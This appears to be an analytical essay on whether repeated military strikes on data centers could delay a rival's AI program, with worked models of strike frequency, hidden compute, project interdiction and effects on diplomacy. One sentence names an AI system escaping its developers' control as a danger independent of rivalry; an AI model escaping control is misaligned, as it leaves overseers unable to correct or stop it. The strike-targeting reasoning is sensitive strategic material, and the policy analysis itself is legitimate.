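An attack can also delay a project by frightening the people who pay for it. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) concluded in May that Iran had tried to create hesitation about the UAE's AI infrastructure and failed. That conclusion may have been premature. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had still not signed a lease by September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war may not be the reason, since the deal had been unsigned for months before the war began. Fear should delay government security projects much less than commercial ones, because commercial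 investors can take their money to a safer country, whereas a government that wants AI for its own security has to build at home.

### What a strike can delay

Chips and the big data centers that hold them are the only major assets that an attacker could destroy repeatedly. Recovery takes a year or more only if the attacker destroys most of the country's chips, because otherwise the government can take chips from less important users. An attack on one or two data centers would probably set a major AI power back by some months.

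The result also depends on what the attacker is trying to prevent. If a rival has already trained the model the attacker fears, the weights survive in another building and the rival needs only enough chips to run them. Bombing might limit how many copies the rival could run, but it would not remove the ability to run the model. If the dangerous model still needs a training run larger than any so far, destroying the compute for that run could delay it by a year or two. The delay would shrink each time researchers found a way to train the model with fewer chips.

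## How often strikes on an AI program would be needed, and what the delay is worth

An attacker who relies on strikes to delay an AI program has to strike again each time the delay runs out, while better methods reduce the compute the program needs. A worked example with invented numbers shows how quickly the attacker's task grows.

Suppose a target needs 100 units of compute to reach a dangerous capability and can build 100 units a year. It has 100 units when the attacker first strikes. Each strike destroys all of the target's compute, and the attacker strikes again as soon as the target has rebuilt enough. If the requirement stays at 100 units, rebuilding takes a year, so the attacker strikes once a year.

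Now let the requirement fall to a third of its level each year, so that after t years it is 100 × 3^(−t) units. If the last strike came at time s, the target has since rebuilt 100 × (t − s) units. It is ready again when

100 × (t − s) = 100 × 3^(−t)

After the first strike, s is zero and the target is ready again at 0.548 years, or 6.6 months. By then it has rebuilt 54.8 units of compute, which is all it needs. The next strike destroys that compute but does not change the requirement. With s at 0.548, the target is ready again at 0.914 years, only 4.4 months later.

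| Further strike | Months since the first strike | Gap in months | Units the target needs by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 55 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 4.4 | 37 |
| 3 | 14.2 | 3.3 | 27 |
| 4 | 16.8 | 2.6 | 21 |
| 5 | 18.9 | 2.1 | 18 |
| 6 | 20.7 | 1.8 | 15 |
| 7 | 22.3 | 1.6 | 13 |
| 8 | 23.7 | 1.4 | 11 |

Delaying the program by two years takes eight further strikes instead of two. The first year takes two of the eight, the second takes six, and a third year would take another 17. By the end of that third year, the strikes would be about two weeks apart, and the attacker would be fighting a continuous air war. The total delay has no ceiling, but each extra year takes about three times as many strikes as the year before.

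### How fast the requirement falls

A fall to a third each year (threefold progress) is close to the rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, but newer estimates are mostly faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

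| The requirement falls each year to | First gap in months | Further strikes in two years |
|---|---|---|
| A half | 7.7 | 4 |
| A third | 6.6 | 8 |
| A sixth | 5.4 | 21 |
| A tenth | 4.8 | About 45 |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is about how little compute developers need to match a capability level that somebody has already reached. A struck program with rivals to copy would be in that position. If the compute needed fell sixtyfold a year, the attacker would have to strike daily before the end of the second year.

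Bombing may also slow the fall in the compute needed to train a model. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* reports that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest past advances. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that methods for very small models may have become only about 20 times more efficient over a decade, compared with a common estimate of 22,000 times for language models in general. At the slower rate, a two-year delay would take three strikes after the first. That is probably too low, because those models are far smaller than anything a government would bomb, and a struck country can still read what others publish. The attacker therefore has to commit to the policy without knowing whether two years will take four strikes or 45.

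### Changing the other assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Further strikes in two years, fixed requirement | Further strikes in two years, requirement falling to a third |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 |
| Each strike destroys 90% of the compute | 2 | 9 |
| Each strike destroys half | 4 | 17 |
| The target builds 200 units a year | 4 | 15 |
| Building starts at 100 units a year and grows 2.6-fold annually | 6 | About 30 |
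| No compute returns for two months after each strike | 1 | 4 |

If a strike misses a tenth of the target's compute, the number of strikes needed changes little, but if it misses half, the number doubles. The growth rate of 2.6-fold comes from Epoch AI, which found in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown that much in a year. A country under attack would probably build more slowly. The change in the last row helps the attacker most. The basic example assumes that replacement chips start arriving the day after a strike. If nothing runs for the first two months instead, the number of further strikes halves.

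The row for 90% destruction assumes that the attacker can find the surviving tenth next time. If the target has hidden some compute where no strike will ever reach it, strikes will eventually stop working. A hidden stock of 10 units is enough by itself once the requirement has fallen to 10, which takes 25 months. With 20 hidden units, it takes less than 18 months. The gaps between strikes shrink toward zero as that point approaches. After that, the target can meet the requirement even if the attacker destroys all the compute it can find.

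Some compute is already hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews attempts to count the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, have no known owner. A million chips would be about 5% of the total, though they need not all belong to one government. Satellites can reliably spot a data center that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models require less compute, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcing an AI treaty to become unworkable. An attacker would also have to find hidden capacity, but without the help of a treaty's inspectors.

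The more each strike costs, the sooner the attacker should stop, though the cost doesn't change how often the target recovers. Suppose a year of delay is worth $40 billion to the attacker. At $10 billion a strike, each one has to gain at least three months, so the attacker should stop after three strikes, which together gain 14 months. At $20 billion a strike, only the first is worthwhile. Counting even a tiny risk of nuclear war could raise the cost so much that every strike in the example would cost far more than the delay is worth.

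*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* describes a much more detailed model, which uses forecasts of compute growth and includes the effect of better AI speeding up research. In it, a one-time attack that destroys 90% of a country's compute has little effect, because so much new compute arrives each year. Continuing to destroy 90% of whatever is built works much better, but no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The target can also respond by giving 90% of its surviving compute to its leading project. This nearly cancels the effect of even some large attacks, and after a weaker one the leading project could end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. The model assumes that the target's government pays whatever rebuilding costs, which is reasonable for a country that believes it is in a race but may overstate how fast others would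 recover.

### A threshold that rises

A defender of repeated strikes could reply that this arithmetic assumes the wrong threshold. In the example, a certain capability is dangerous however strong the attacker has become. But if the attacker mainly fears domination, the danger depends on how close the target comes to the attacker's level. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that there is no fixed point at which superintelligence brings supremacy and that "the gap in capabilities is what counts". *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise argues that a state that built human-level AI first would still have to turn it into wealth and power.

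*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of better methods. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that those who already have a lot of compute can do more with it. Under an absolute threshold, the access effect shortens the gaps between strikes. Under a relative threshold, the performance effect raises the threshold at the same time.

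If the threshold starts at 100 units and rises with the attacker's own compute, better methods cancel out as long as both sides have them. If the attacker's compute grows by 20% a year while the target still builds 100 units a year, the gaps between strikes are about 15, 21 and 35 months, and the target never catches up after the fourth strike. If the attacker's compute grows faster than about 45% a year, one strike is enough. If the attacker's compute and the target's rate of building both grow by 20% a year, the gap stays at about 13 months. These results are far better than any in the earlier tables, and they make a serious case for the policy.

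This argument applies mainly to a leader, though. The threshold rises quickly only if the attacker is advancing quickly, and a leader that is pulling away has the least need to strike. A state that is behind and wants to stop the leader benefits much less from its own progress.

The reply also covers only some of the dangers. An AI system that escapes its developers' control, or helps someone design a pathogen, is just as dangerous when another country has a better one. The threshold for these dangers is therefore absolute. Because of the access effect, any country with about 11 units could reach the capability after two years in the example, so the attacker would have to watch, and perhaps strike, many states instead of one.

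### The slowest chain of tasks

Compute is the only thing the target lacks in the example. A real program has many tasks, and destroying something delays the program only if the rest of the work has to wait for a replacement. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, worked this out for a fictional country building its first bombs. They measured the project's length by its slowest chain of tasks, in which each task has to wait for the one before. Tasks outside that chain have some time to spare, so if one with two weeks to spare falls six weeks behind, the project finishes four weeks late.

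The attacker chooses a limited number of tasks to delay, by anything from a trade embargo to bombing. The target sees which tasks were delayed and replans, moving money to urgent tasks or switching to another technical route. The attacker therefore has to choose the tasks whose delay will hurt the target most after it has adapted as well as it can.

Without interference, the project took 260 weeks. One well-chosen action extended it to 316 weeks, and two, three and four actions extended it to about 350, 352 and 368. The first action added 56 weeks and the next three together added 52, though the later figures could be somewhat higher because the computer did not always find the best choice. With two actions, secrecy added only eight weeks, since a target that noticed nothing finished in 356 weeks and one that knew what was coming finished in 348. The attacker did well against an informed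 target because every technical route shared one vulnerable step.

An AI power usually has several projects that could each reach the dangerous capability. If three projects would reach it in 24, 26 and 30 months, setting the fastest back by a year delays the country by only two months, because the second project then finishes first. Setting the two fastest back by a year gains six months, and the attacker has to set back all three to gain the full year. A country with ten capable companies is even harder to delay, unless they all depend on something the attacker can hit.

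Compute is the obvious thing to strike because every project needs it. But it gets easier to supply as projects need less of it, and it may not always be what limits a program. If researchers need another ten months to work out how to train a model and replacement chips would take six, destroying the chips delays nothing. The worked example therefore overstates the delay from a strike whenever research is limiting the program more than chips are.

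Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker takes all its actions before the project begins and that the target then adapts once, but they suggest rerunning the model as events unfold. Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015), in *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, study a version in which task durations are uncertain. In *The Project Scheduling Interdiction Problem with Delay Groups* (2026), a single action can slow a group of tasks, which is closer to the case of AI companies that share suppliers.

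### What the time could buy

Brown and colleagues wanted delay because diplomacy may take months or years to succeed. In the worked example, delaying the program long enough to reach an agreement would take five strikes in all if the agreement needed 18 months, and 26 if it needed three years.

People who want to slow AI down by peaceful means disagree about how much time is enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants developers to slow their own progress so that safety work can keep up. He says the time gained must be used wisely, and thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an international deal. A few strikes could in principle gain enough time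 if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, strikes alone would need to continue long after the gaps between them had shrunk to days.

Small obstacles delay AI development only slightly. Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in their own research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep working with the previous model. A program that has been struck can also keep working with its surviving models, if it has chips to run them.

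Delaying a rival gives safety research more time only if the attacker also slows down. Otherwise the world reaches dangerous AI just as soon, in a different country. An attacker that is ahead could slow down by as much as it had delayed its rival, and spend those months on safety while keeping its original lead. Lifland would slow China down for roughly this purpose, but only if negotiations had failed and China was determined to race. This is a problem for the case for a relative threshold, which relies on the attacker racing ahead, because months spent on safety don't widen the lead.

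Building defenses is a more modest use of the time. A government could fix vulnerable software, prepare for pandemics or protect its own data centers. Most of that work would remain useful after the strikes stopped, and it would also help against countries the attacker never struck.

A change of government in the target country is much harder to plan for. Bombing and sanctions did not bring down Saddam Hussein, and killing Ali Khamenei only brought his son to power. The attacker's government may well change first, and its successor may not want to continue the strikes.

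If the attacker pursues none of these, it ends up worse off than when it began. Before the first strike in the example, a target starting from nothing would have needed a year to become ready. After two years of strikes, the requirement has fallen so far that the target would need about five weeks. An attacker that stops then has spent $90 billion, at $10 billion a strike, and faces an angrier rival with more reason to hide its work.

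### Whether strikes help or harm an agreement

Supporters of MAIM argue that force helps diplomacy by creating leverage, which they hope to use to obtain inspections. Delaney adds that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI, which would make the United States more willing to agree to a joint slowdown. Delaney also warns that if China attacked American projects while racing ahead, the United States would probably escalate.

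*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* argues the opposite, calling the time gained by strikes "low quality". An attack shows the target that its rival is an immediate threat, so the target moves its projects into protected sites under military control and prioritizes weapons over safety. It might accept monitoring under threat of force, but it would then have a strong incentive to cheat. If it won the race anyway, it might also be less likely to use its AI with restraint.

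Strikes that delay a program can still make a deal less likely if they damage the talks enough. Suppose negotiations have a 5% chance of succeeding in any month and the target will be ready in six months. The chance of a deal before then is 26%. If strikes extend that to two years but cut the monthly chance to 1%, the overall chance falls to 21%. Quadrupling the time improves the chance of a deal only if the monthly chance stays above about a quarter of its original level.

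The record in Iraq and Iran suggests that strikes do more harm than threats. The threat of invasion, not the Desert Fox airstrikes, got inspectors back into Iraq, and Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors after it was bombed. The ceasefire Iran later signed with the United States collapsed within three weeks. These cases may be too pessimistic a guide for AI, since neither country had much to gain from a deal that its enemies would also have to obey.

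The United States and China could offer each other the same limits. According to CNAS, their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. A threat to attack AI projects might give both governments a reason to use that channel, but after an actual strike they would first have to discuss how to avoid a war.
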